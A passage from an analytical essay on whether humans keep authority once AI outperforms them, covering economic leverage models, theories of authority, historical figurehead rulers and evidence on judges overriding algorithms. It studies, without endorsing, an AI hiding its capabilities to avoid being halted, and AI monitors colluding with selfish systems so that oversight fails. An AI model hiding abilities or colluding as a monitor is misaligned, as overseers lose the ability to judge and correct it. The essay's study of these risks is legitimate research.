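Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Most restrictions on AI give up some of its benefits, so companies have reason to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone falls behind its rivals.

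### How strong the argument about institutions is

Kulveit and colleagues may overstate how much governments' service to people depends on needing them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again. Norway has received oil money for half a century and is still a democracy. These cases suggest that institutions can keep protecting people who are no longer useful, especially institutions that were already strong when the money arrived.

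But pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's government, however much oil it sells, still needs its citizens to serve as judges and soldiers and to keep the country running. No country has yet had courts, an army and an economy that all worked without people, so neither side's view has been tested.

A second objection is that if every AI does what its owner wants, human wishes still decide everything. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system could follow its instructions while the overall result drifted away from what people want. A lobbying firm's AI that faithfully served its client would make the laws worse for everyone else. The client might dislike the overall outcome too, but it would lose business if it alone stopped lobbying.

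Owners may not stay in charge for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. When technology changes fast, people who build new fortunes soon overtake those who only collect rent. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners lose influence than that they become poor. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for a worse possibility, that people become too weak to defend their property rights.

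In *Obsolescence without hostility* (*AI & Society*), Mishra (2026) describes a loss that secure property would not prevent. People once had to take part in common projects because resources were scarce, and taking part gave them roles, recognition and a sense of purpose. If machines do everything better without human help, what people do no longer affects how things turn out. Mishra expects optimization to remove the differences that gave people distinct functions, without any violence, and calls the result "extinction by success". On this account, meaning can't come from private choices alone. Bostrom's wedding singer, whom no machine could replace, is a small-scale counterexample. Mishra's claim is more plausible for collective achievements such as governing a country.

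### A model of leverage

Mohseni asks under what conditions people and AI would both be better off for having each other, which biologists call a mutualism. The analysis separates what people would get if negotiations with AI failed from what they had before AI existed. Bargaining protects them only from doing worse than if negotiations failed, so they could accept a deal and still be worse off than before AI. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger, for example, prefers this to a fight but would have been better off if they had never met. Many hopeful accounts instead assume that if both sides accept a deal, both gain from it.

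The model divides one unit of resources between humanity and AI. Its main variables are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that people get; the AI gets 1 − x |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI, higher afterwards) |
| x_h | Share that makes people exactly as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | Share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning |
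| κ | The AI's capability: its output per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that remains without human help |
| α | The AI's alignment: how much weight it gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | Damage people can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
| δ | Fraction of their welfare before AI that people lose if bargaining fails |
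| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

Human welfare in the model's calculations is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Welfare rises with the share, but more and more slowly. Before AI, people held everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when sx = 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, s is 10, and the share people need to be as well off as before, x_h, is 0.1.

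Suppose keeping human workers and institutions functioning takes twice as much, x̄ = 0.2, and the AI gives no weight to human welfare (α = 0). The AI produces θκ if it keeps everything, because people then contribute nothing, and 0.8κ if it gives people a fifth, because they then contribute.

| Independence θ | Output if the AI keeps everything | Output if it gives people 0.2 | Can both sides gain? |
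|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50κ | 0.80κ | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.75κ | 0.80κ | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.85κ | 0.80κ | No |
| 1 | 1.00κ | 0.80κ | No |

The limit is at θ = 0.8. In general, the AI gains from a deal only if it gives away less than 1 − θ, and people have to get more than x_h and at least x̄. Some share satisfies all three conditions if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because κ multiplies the AI's output equally with and without human help. Whether an AI would have to pay people therefore depends on whether it still needs them, not on how capable it is. For this reason, Mohseni recommends that people monitor how much AI depends on human work, chips and electricity as well as how capable it is. Smith's argument about comparative advantage shows only that people add something to production, so θ is below 1. For both sides to gain, the condition also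 requires that what people add be worth more than the share they need.

An AI may leave people worse off even if it depends on them completely. Suppose that AI makes resources only four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before, and that a fifth is enough to keep them working. An AI with almost all the bargaining power will offer them a fifth. Their welfare will then be about 13% lower than before AI, but they will accept if conflict would leave them even worse off.

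Competition can raise or lower the share people get. If several AI systems want to work with the same people, they compete by offering them a larger share, but never above 1 − θ. If several identical groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. So whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, has the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group with that control stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares about no one. Everyone else loses their protection much earlier, and then depends on how both the small group and the AI treat them.

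### When the AI no longer needs anyone

At θ = 1 people have nothing to sell, but they may still be able to do damage, perhaps by cutting off power or destroying data centres. The AI will accept a deal if it would lose less that way than by fighting. The deal leaves people better off than before AI only if γ is greater than x_h. With s = 10, this means people must be able to make the AI lose more than 10% of its potential output. Bales similarly suggests that AI systems might leave Earth to humans who have sufficiently destructive weapons.

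Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. The protection may also be temporary. If people can destroy 15 units of output and the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.15 and people are safe. If the AI's output grows to 200 and people can still destroy only 15, γ falls to 0.075 and they are no longer safe. To keep their leverage, people would have to increase the damage they can do as fast as the AI increases its output.

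Without either kind of leverage, people do as well as they did before AI only if the AI cares about them. How much it has to care depends on what else it could do with the resources. For a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power, Mohseni derives the minimum alignment as

α* = κ / (κ + u′)

where u′ is the extra welfare people would get from a little more than x_h. When s is 10, u′ is about 3.7. The minimum is then about 0.73 for an AI with a capability of 10, and about 0.96 at a capability of 100. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on the units in which one measures output and welfare, but α* approaches 1 in any fixed units if capability keeps growing and nothing else changes.

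Growth could prevent this. If AI made people's resources more productive as fast as its own capability grew, people would need an ever smaller share, and α* would stay at about 0.73 in this example. Mohseni accepts the point but doubts that people's needs will shrink that far, because they will always require some land, food and energy. An AI that soon had all it wanted would not need near-perfect alignment either. So in the model, Barnett's argument holds if people care only about consumption and the AI's goals are limited. If people also value being able to correct the AI, it must care about them to some degree even when its goals are limited. The more often they are likely to correct it, the more it must care, because correction interferes with its goals.

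Alignment also has to survive competition between AI systems. An AI that leaves people 20% of its resources grows more slowly than a selfish one that leaves them nothing. Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take away 30% of what they have. The average penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% a selfish system saves, so selfish systems spread. Doubling the average penalty to 30% stops them if the monitors are reliable. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, some of them will be selfish too, and selfish systems take over once they make up more than a third of that population.

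People have the most leverage early on, so they have a reason to use it then. An AI that is becoming stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. People who foresee this may stop its development, even though both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding commitment would avoid that loss, and Mohseni advises making one while people can still refuse to go on. Stopping in time also requires knowing how capable the AI is. But a policy of halting any AI that proves too capable would give even a well-meaning AI a reason to hide its abilities, if it valued being allowed to continue and was unlikely to be caught.

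### What the model proves and what it assumes

Mohseni proves the conditions for a deal, the minimum alignment and the point at which selfish systems spread, so these results hold wherever the model describes the situation correctly. But Mohseni only assumes that growing capability makes AI more independent of people and a better bargainer, and that it makes conflict less harmful to the AI and more harmful to people. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, for example, θ might never get close to 1. The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect also assumes that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to people. The result about selfish systems assumes that systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, but developers also decide which systems to copy, and they might choose generous ones.

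Whether people end up worse off than before AI also depends on δ. If an AI has no use for anything people own, δ is zero. People would no longer be partners in anything, but they could go on living as they did before.

Mohseni replies to Hanson that a law protecting people after they have lost their leverage needs an enforcer. The enforcer must be either another AI, which may or may not care about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Hanson's account offers a third possibility, in which robots enforce the law because they need it for their dealings with one another, and human owners benefit without anyone caring about them. Most of Mohseni's results can't rule this out, because they treat all AI systems as a single party that has no such dealings. People in Hanson's world would still depend on the robots not finding a way to exclude them. The philosopher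 Philip Pettit holds that having arbitrary power over someone is enough to dominate them, even if the power is never used. By that standard, people living under a law that only machines could enforce or change would already be dominated, even if they lived comfortably on their investments.

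## Whether authority depends on superior ability

Song's main objection to the obsolescence thesis was that it makes performance the only criterion for filling an institutional role. If the best governor is automatically the rightful or actual governor, people lose that role as soon as a machine governs better than they do. The control thesis requires that at least the role of principal not depend on superior ability, because Harriet has to remain Robbie's principal after Robbie has surpassed her at everything.

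The assumption that authority depends on superior ability could mean that whoever would do a job best ought to have it, or that whoever does it best ends up with it. People often reject the first claim and believe the second. They may think a general had no right to seize power and still not be surprised that he succeeded. Philosophers have mostly argued about who ought to rule, but history is better evidence about who ends up ruling.

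### The expert and the boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund admits that voting on a life-and-death medical decision would be stupid, but he points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even a brilliant surgeon has no right to cut open a stranger without asking. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Expertise is a tempting one, but relying on it alone commits the expert/boss fallacy.

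Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, instead defends a human role on the grounds that some questions, such as the proper immigration policy, have no single right answer. He expects people to keep making these value judgements while AI takes over decisions about facts, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. If immigration policy does have a right answer and an AI is wiser about it than people are, Schneier's argument no longer supports a human role, though Estlund's still might.

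Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't entitle someone to rule, because a justification for coercing people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Crazy or vicious objections can be set aside under this standard, but merely mistaken ones still count. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he gives the example that Catholics might be right about what the law should be and still not be entitled to rule everyone else. The same applies to economists. Experts may also share a bias that nobody has thought to check for, so it isn't unreasonable to doubt them.

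In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that "because I know best" seems a much better justification for authority than "because there are more of us". He also argued that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

For now, anyone could reasonably doubt an AI that claimed to govern best, since nobody can verify its goals. But if it had run a country superbly for fifty years, and only a crazy or vicious person would still deny its expertise, Estlund's objection could no longer rely much on such doubt, and his own theory might even favour the AI. He defends democracy as the most accurate procedure among those that all reasonable people can accept. He also argues that refusing consent to a system like trial by jury would be wrong, partly because juries are fairly good at finding the truth,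 and that this gives the system authority even over people who were never asked to consent. An AI government that all reasonable people could accept would be more accurate than an election, so refusing consent to it might be wrong too. Estlund conjectures that no comparison between "knowers" and everyone else will ever be acceptable to all reasonable people, but he had human knowers in mind.

### Authority as a service

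The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes authority depend much more on performance. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify submitting one's will to somebody else's, and answers with the "service conception" of authority. Placani (2021) sets out its two conditions in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A person must do better at what she already has reason to do by following the authority than by relying on her own judgement, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for herself.

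When both conditions hold, the authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well does better by following the board than by devising her own policy, and she loses little by not deciding the matter herself.

The finance minister's adviser, which is always right, easily meets the first condition. By Raz's test, the minister should probably obey it, and so should everyone else, because no one is as good at budgets. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) had already applied Raz's conception of authority to government decisions made with AI.

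Even so, the adviser would have less discretion than a ruler usually has, because Raz requires an authority to base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The adviser would make the final decisions, but it would have to make them for the citizens' sake. Russell's design leaves people in much the same position once the machine has nothing more to learn from them.

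People could resist by appealing to Raz's second condition. They might think it more important to write their own constitution than to have the best one. Placani doubts that anyone can settle this by weighing the value of deciding for oneself against the value of deciding well, because the two may have no common measure.

People also have to be able to know that the authority meets the conditions. Tony Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this might not be possible with a superintelligence. Economists can estimate what inflation would have been under a different central bank, but a superintelligence might change so much at once that nobody could say how the country would have fared without it. It could also foresee and influence the statistics people use to judge it.

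In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that an expert's authority exists to compensate for other people's unreliability, so it fails if obeying the expert exposes them to much the same problem. A minister who can't tell a good budget from a bad one may also be unable to tell whether her adviser has begun to work for someone else.

Darwall (2011) makes a more basic objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that good results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A saver who would be richer if she did whatever her financial adviser said has a good reason to listen to him, but she doesn't wrong him if she buys a boat against his advice. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise concludes that Raz's test misses what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If these critics are right, an AI could give better advice than any human without acquiring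 a right to be obeyed.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Some philosophers defend "epistocracy", rule by the knowledgeable. Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* singles out his answer to Estlund as especially clever. Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but claims that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others. Similarly, a defendant can object to jurors who slept through the trial without claiming that the cleverest person in town should decide the case.

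Whether this argument disqualifies all humans depends on how the standard of competence is set. A fixed standard wouldn't disqualify them all, because an attentive juror doesn't become incompetent when a better one comes along. But people often raise their standards when something better becomes available. A patient today could fairly object to a surgeon who had only the skills of the best surgeon in 1850. If AI governments made wars and recessions rare, citizens might come to see an all-human cabinet in the same way. Even then, Brennan's principle would only disqualify the humans, and wouldn't by itself give the AI a right to replace them.

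Another critique, *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection does not rule out every plausible form of epistocracy. It adds that expertise still may not justify extra power, because the available options may depend on who is choosing. For example, people might accept a painful tax from an elected government but evade the same tax if a machine imposed it. A mediocre choice from the government's options could then be better than the best choice from the machine's. This is a reason for human rule, but it disappears if people get used to the machine or if the machine can collect the tax anyway.

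### Rost's test

Rost thinks these theories share an unstated assumption, which he calls "cognitive comparability," that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can follow a politician's reasons, judge the results and tell when someone has abused power. To see how much depends on this assumption, Rost sets six conditions for giving an institution authority and applies each to an existing one before he considers a superintelligence.

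| Condition | What it requires | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification for holding power, beyond being useful | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to explain, and penalties for poor work | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
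| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

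Existing institutions have mixed results. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but did not let it determine sentences. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Central banks do well on accountability because they publish minutes and testify to legislatures, and their leaders can be replaced through the appointments process. If a bank's minutes are vague, the legislature can still use testimony and appointments to hold it accountable.

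A Roman dictator had full emergency powers but had to give them up within six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this to limits on the dictator's advantage, a community that expected him to step down, and the consequences he would have faced if he hadn't.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with a modest job, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. It tries to do the job properly, people have a legal right to override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. It still fails four of the six conditions for reasons that better engineering alone wouldn't remove. For example, its mandate would tend to grow. Legislatures that saw it succeed might give it more work, and if it exceeded its powers in an emergency and saved lives, they would probably approve of this afterwards.

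A legislature must be able to evaluate an institution's work before it can accept the institution's reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions. Weakness in one of these checks on a central bank needn't affect the others, but all of them would fail together for a superintelligence whose work the legislature couldn't evaluate.

One might object that Rost has rigged the test, since its conditions come from democratic theory and people by definition can't match the machine. He replies that rigged conditions would have failed all the existing bodies. That shows the test can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The result depends largely on his expectation that people won't be able to follow the machine's reasoning even with full access to it. A superior mind might instead find solutions that people could never have found but can understand,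 as students understand proofs they couldn't have invented. Rost concedes that if the reasoning is hidden but not beyond human understanding, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem.

His findings also do little to support the control thesis. They imply that a superintelligent ruler would lack legitimacy by present standards, but the checks people would need to stay in charge would fail.

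### Laws that humans didn't write

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI to write, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it. He thinks this will unsettle any theory that bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. In a small early example, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters in 2023 that ChatGPT had drafted. The law was valid because the councillors voted for it, so they kept the role of legislator even though ChatGPT did the drafting.

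Some lawyers would give ability more weight. Kolt cites Eugene Volokh, who argues that if software could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, people should in principle accept it as a judge. This argument plainly assumes that superior ability should confer authority. Kolt's concerns about the rule of law partly answer it. A superhuman lawmaker could change rules faster than people could learn them, write judgments they couldn't understand, or demand precautions they couldn't take. People can't obey a law they have no way of knowing, however well the machine reasoned when it wrote it. Kolt also considers it circular to rely on law to restrain AI when AI increasingly writes the law.

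The law has never based legal status on intelligence. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that companies, Indian temples and a river in New Zealand count as legal persons, while Roman slaves did not. Some slaves managed business affairs for their masters under an arrangement called *peculium*, but a slave could be much better at business than his master and gain no legal standing from it. States decide who counts as a person, and Chesterman thinks any state could extend the status to AI but none has to. This power helps humans only while they hold it, and he asks whether humanity will "still control the pen" by the time the question of AI personhood arises.

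The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2019 that this makes superintelligence a political problem. He thinks other writers are wrong to treat it as a technological problem of controlling what the machine does. He argues that their approach rests on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave and could bring about the catastrophe it aims to prevent. He thinks people should instead look for a way to coexist peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), which deals with AI in economic decision-making, also objects to framing the risks as technical rather than political.

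Totschnig's approach doesn't require humans to be the best at anything, since countries of very unequal ability make treaties. But it requires both sides to be vulnerable, and humans may lose their leverage. A political settlement would still need technical work, because people would have to know whether the machine was complying.

### Officeholders with abler agents

The factual claim that roles go to whoever performs best is easier to test. Less able or less informed people have often held authority over more capable agents, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries.

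Shareholders in a large company usually know far less about its business than its managers do. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that where thousands of Americans each owned a few shares, control had largely passed to management. Shareholders kept their formal authority because company law still let them elect the directors. They also kept some power, since an investor can compare oil companies' profits without knowing how to drill. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded bigger investors to replace three directors against management's wishes.

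Elected ministers also have authority over people with more expertise. The sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Elections and law keep the minister in office, often with real power. In Britain, a department's top official who thinks some spending is poor value can ask the minister for a written direction, and must carry it out if she gives one. In 2015 two ministers used this procedure to give £3 million to the charity Kids Company, which closed within days of getting the money. The ministers had the authority to overrule the official, even though the official's judgement proved better.

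Japan's emperors kept their title after losing much of their power. Minamoto no Yoritomo became shogun, or military ruler, in 1192, and warriors governed in the emperor's name for most of the time until 1868. Tradition held that the imperial family descended from the sun goddess, and a shogun needed an imperial appointment to stand above rival lords. *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr, 2015) distinguishes authorities that perform a function from those that embody a group's identity, and the emperors survived as the second kind. When the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to take power back by force in 1221, he lost and spent the rest of his life in exile. In the sixteenth century, Emperor Go-Nara waited ten years for his enthronement ceremony because the court couldn't pay for it. Acting in the emperor's name helped the shogun's enemies overthrow his government in 1868, but the leaders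 of the revolt then made most of the decisions.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks eventually lost even the title. By the late seventh century their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, commanded the army and ran the government. Loyalty to the royal family protected the kings for a while. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and his enemies killed him. Charles Martel left the throne empty after a king died in 737, but his sons found it wise to install another, Childeric III, in 743. One of them, Pippin, later asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power. According to the Frankish annals, the pope answered that it was better to give the title to the man who had the power. In 751 Pippin became king and sent Childeric to a monastery. (Most accounts of how useless the last Merovingians were come from Pippin's side.)

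These cases show that an institutional role does not automatically pass to whoever performs it best. Even the pope's answer was about power, not ability. But in all of these cases the title lasted for some time, and many other rulers lost title and power at the same time. The cases also suggest that a role is effective rather than nominal when its holder can judge results and has alternatives. Shareholders and ministers could judge at least some results and turn to other managers or advisers, while an emperor who disliked the shogun had no other army to call on.

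### How far the cases carry over to AI

In all these cases both parties were human, and the gap in ability between them was small compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. A minister could become a decent economist with a few years of study. Shareholders can read company accounts because other humans wrote them for shareholders to read. Each party also understood what the other wanted and feared. The Romans could expect Cincinnatus to care about his reputation, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about its own.

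They also needed each other. Managers need investors' money, and officials need someone with a mandate from voters to approve what they do. All the emperor gave the shoguns was his approval, which was valuable because other Japanese lords respected it. Pippin stopped needing Childeric once the pope had offered him another way to look legitimate. Similarly, an AI, or the company that owned it, could need the human minister's signature on the budget for as long as taxpayers, soldiers and judges refused to act without it. If machines took over those roles, the signature would matter only if the machines also required it.

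## What happened to human roles where machines already perform better

Pippin and the managers of ExxonMobil were humans who outperformed other humans. Machines have been better than people at certain jobs for decades, and those jobs show what happens when the abler party isn't human. Some people lost their jobs, but many kept them for reasons that vary by job, so roles don't always follow performance.

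### Predicting how people will behave

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple formulas often predict patients' behaviour at least as well as clinicians do. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared the two on predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference to this pattern, but they did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

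Clinicians still make the diagnoses. Formulas' average advantage of 10%, with near ties in many studies, gives a hospital little reason to reorganise. People are also good at collecting information about a patient, even if they are poor at combining it into a diagnosis, so someone still has to gather the data for a formula. Licensing laws also leave the diagnosis to a qualified person, whether or not a formula would do better.

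American bail judges make a similar prediction. They decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on whether they expect the person to miss court or commit a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make the same prediction and estimated how much it could improve on the judges' decisions.

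Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record, because the judge may have jailed them over something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse.

Their solution relies on courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, because chance decided who went to which judge. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they can observe, and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. They then compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups are the same size, and no one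 has to guess what a jailed person would have done. (For defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed, they had to try out a range of assumptions.)

In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but every category fell, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these reductions while also reducing racial disparities.

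*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the judges' errors. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They also relied too heavily on the current charge, so a dangerous defendant arrested for something minor had a good chance of release. A second algorithm, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better at reducing crime than the judges did, because it had learned their general habits without their inconsistency.

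The software in courtrooms is not necessarily better than the judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use are old-fashioned scoring formulas, and they found only one machine-learning system in service, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Six common pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of them, the Public Safety Assessment, made more mistakes than human judges in a study of cash bail because it was too harsh. But the finding that untrained volunteers can match the sentencing program COMPAS probably overstates how well people predict, because the researchers told the volunteers after each case whether they had been right. Judges don't get this feedback, and people did considerably worse in studies without it.

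Even if an algorithm predicted risk perfectly, someone would still have to make a value judgement. If a defendant has a 35% chance of committing a crime, someone has to decide whether that is enough to jail him, and data can't determine how many harmless people it is worth jailing to prevent one crime. This is a reason to have a human in charge of bail policy, but not much of a reason to have a judge decide each case, because a legislature could set the threshold once and let an algorithm apply it. Judges decide individual cases because the law requires it, and the algorithm's advantage has not changed the law.

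### When people overrule the machine

Many American judges now see an algorithm's recommendation and are free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether ignoring it helps. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had used a risk score for years and frequently overrode it.

A judge might override the score just because she is more lenient, and leniency is not a measure of skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. If she released 70%, so did the algorithm, and any difference in misconduct came from which defendants each chose.

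Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, human discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They used the recorded facts much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release. They were much more likely than the skilled judges to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups were similar in age, politics and experience, so a court would struggle to tell them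 apart from their CVs.

In Russell's off-switch game, Harriet's right to veto a hotel booking depended on her having information that Robbie lacked. By that standard, a well-designed machine would defer to about six of the city's 62 judges and overrule the rest, but the law gives all 62 the final decision. Most of these judges therefore keep that role even though the machine performs better, and their power is real, since a bad override can send someone to jail.

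The first randomized trial of such a tool in real courts found that it made little difference. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges jailed or released the wrong people about as often with it as without it. Perhaps the judges would have made most of the same decisions anyway. A Virginia study found that algorithmic advice influenced sentences less over time, whereas one would expect its influence to grow if judges were getting lazy.

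Other professions offer examples of both good and bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### Whether required review does any good

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to review the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks the requirement may even be harmful, because an agency can buy a bad algorithm, assign an official to review its decisions, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies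 show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that evidence to public review.

Later research mostly supports his pessimism, although people failed in different ways. The bail judges intervened too much. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises, human monitors who could correct a machine's recommendations were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

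*Humanwashing* (2026) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled over a hundred studies in which people and AI worked together, and found that the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Accuracy therefore fails as a justification for human review as the machine improves. *Humanwashing* objects that the phrase "human in the loop" is so vague that it is practically meaningless. It could describe a skilled bail judge, an inattentive monitor, or a finance minister who signs whatever her adviser recommends.

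These studies measure accuracy, but a reviewer can serve other purposes. A defendant may want to plead with somebody who can understand him, or to know whom to blame. The reviewer doesn't have to outperform the algorithm to provide these benefits, but she does need some effective power over the decision, since there isn't much point in pleading with someone who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

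### Chess players and line judges

Machines outclass chess champions by a wider margin than they outclass bail judges. A free chess program on a phone would beat any human alive. Yet humans still compete for the world title, which Gukesh Dommaraju took from Ding Liren in December 2024 in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund. Spectators want to see which person will win, much as a bride may want a friend to sing at her wedding rather than a better singer.

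Chess grandmasters used to be the authorities on whether a move was good. Now a beginner watching at home can recognize a champion's blunder before the champion does, because an engine's evaluation appears beside the board.

Human chess skill still decides games mainly where the rules keep engines out. Over-the-board tournaments forbid engines, and organisers search players for phones. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, allows engines, and most top-level games now end in draws. For a time, people hoped that a human working with an engine would stay ahead of an engine alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Engines have since improved so much that it is hard to see what most people could add.

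In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and software that call every ball, ending a 147-year tradition. About 300 line judges had worked at the tournament, and some 80 came back as match assistants. A line judge's call is only useful if it is right, and few spectators came to watch the line judges, so there was little reason to keep them once the cameras were more reliable. The French Open still had human line judges in 2025, partly because balls leave marks on clay that an umpire can inspect.

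Wimbledon kept its chair umpires, since someone has to manage the players and deal with whatever the cameras can't. On 6 July 2025 an operator accidentally switched off the electronic line-calling system on part of Centre Court while Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal. The system missed three balls. Nobody had told the umpire that it was off, but he called two of them out himself. On the third he stopped play, and when the officials couldn't establish where the ball had landed, he ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova was furious, because she would have won the game if he had called the ball out.

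The umpire acted as a backup, but not a very good one. With a machine calling every ball, an umpire has less reason to watch the lines closely and gets less practice at judging them. After tracing the fault to human error, Wimbledon reduced human control by changing the system so that operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking by hand.

### Radiologists

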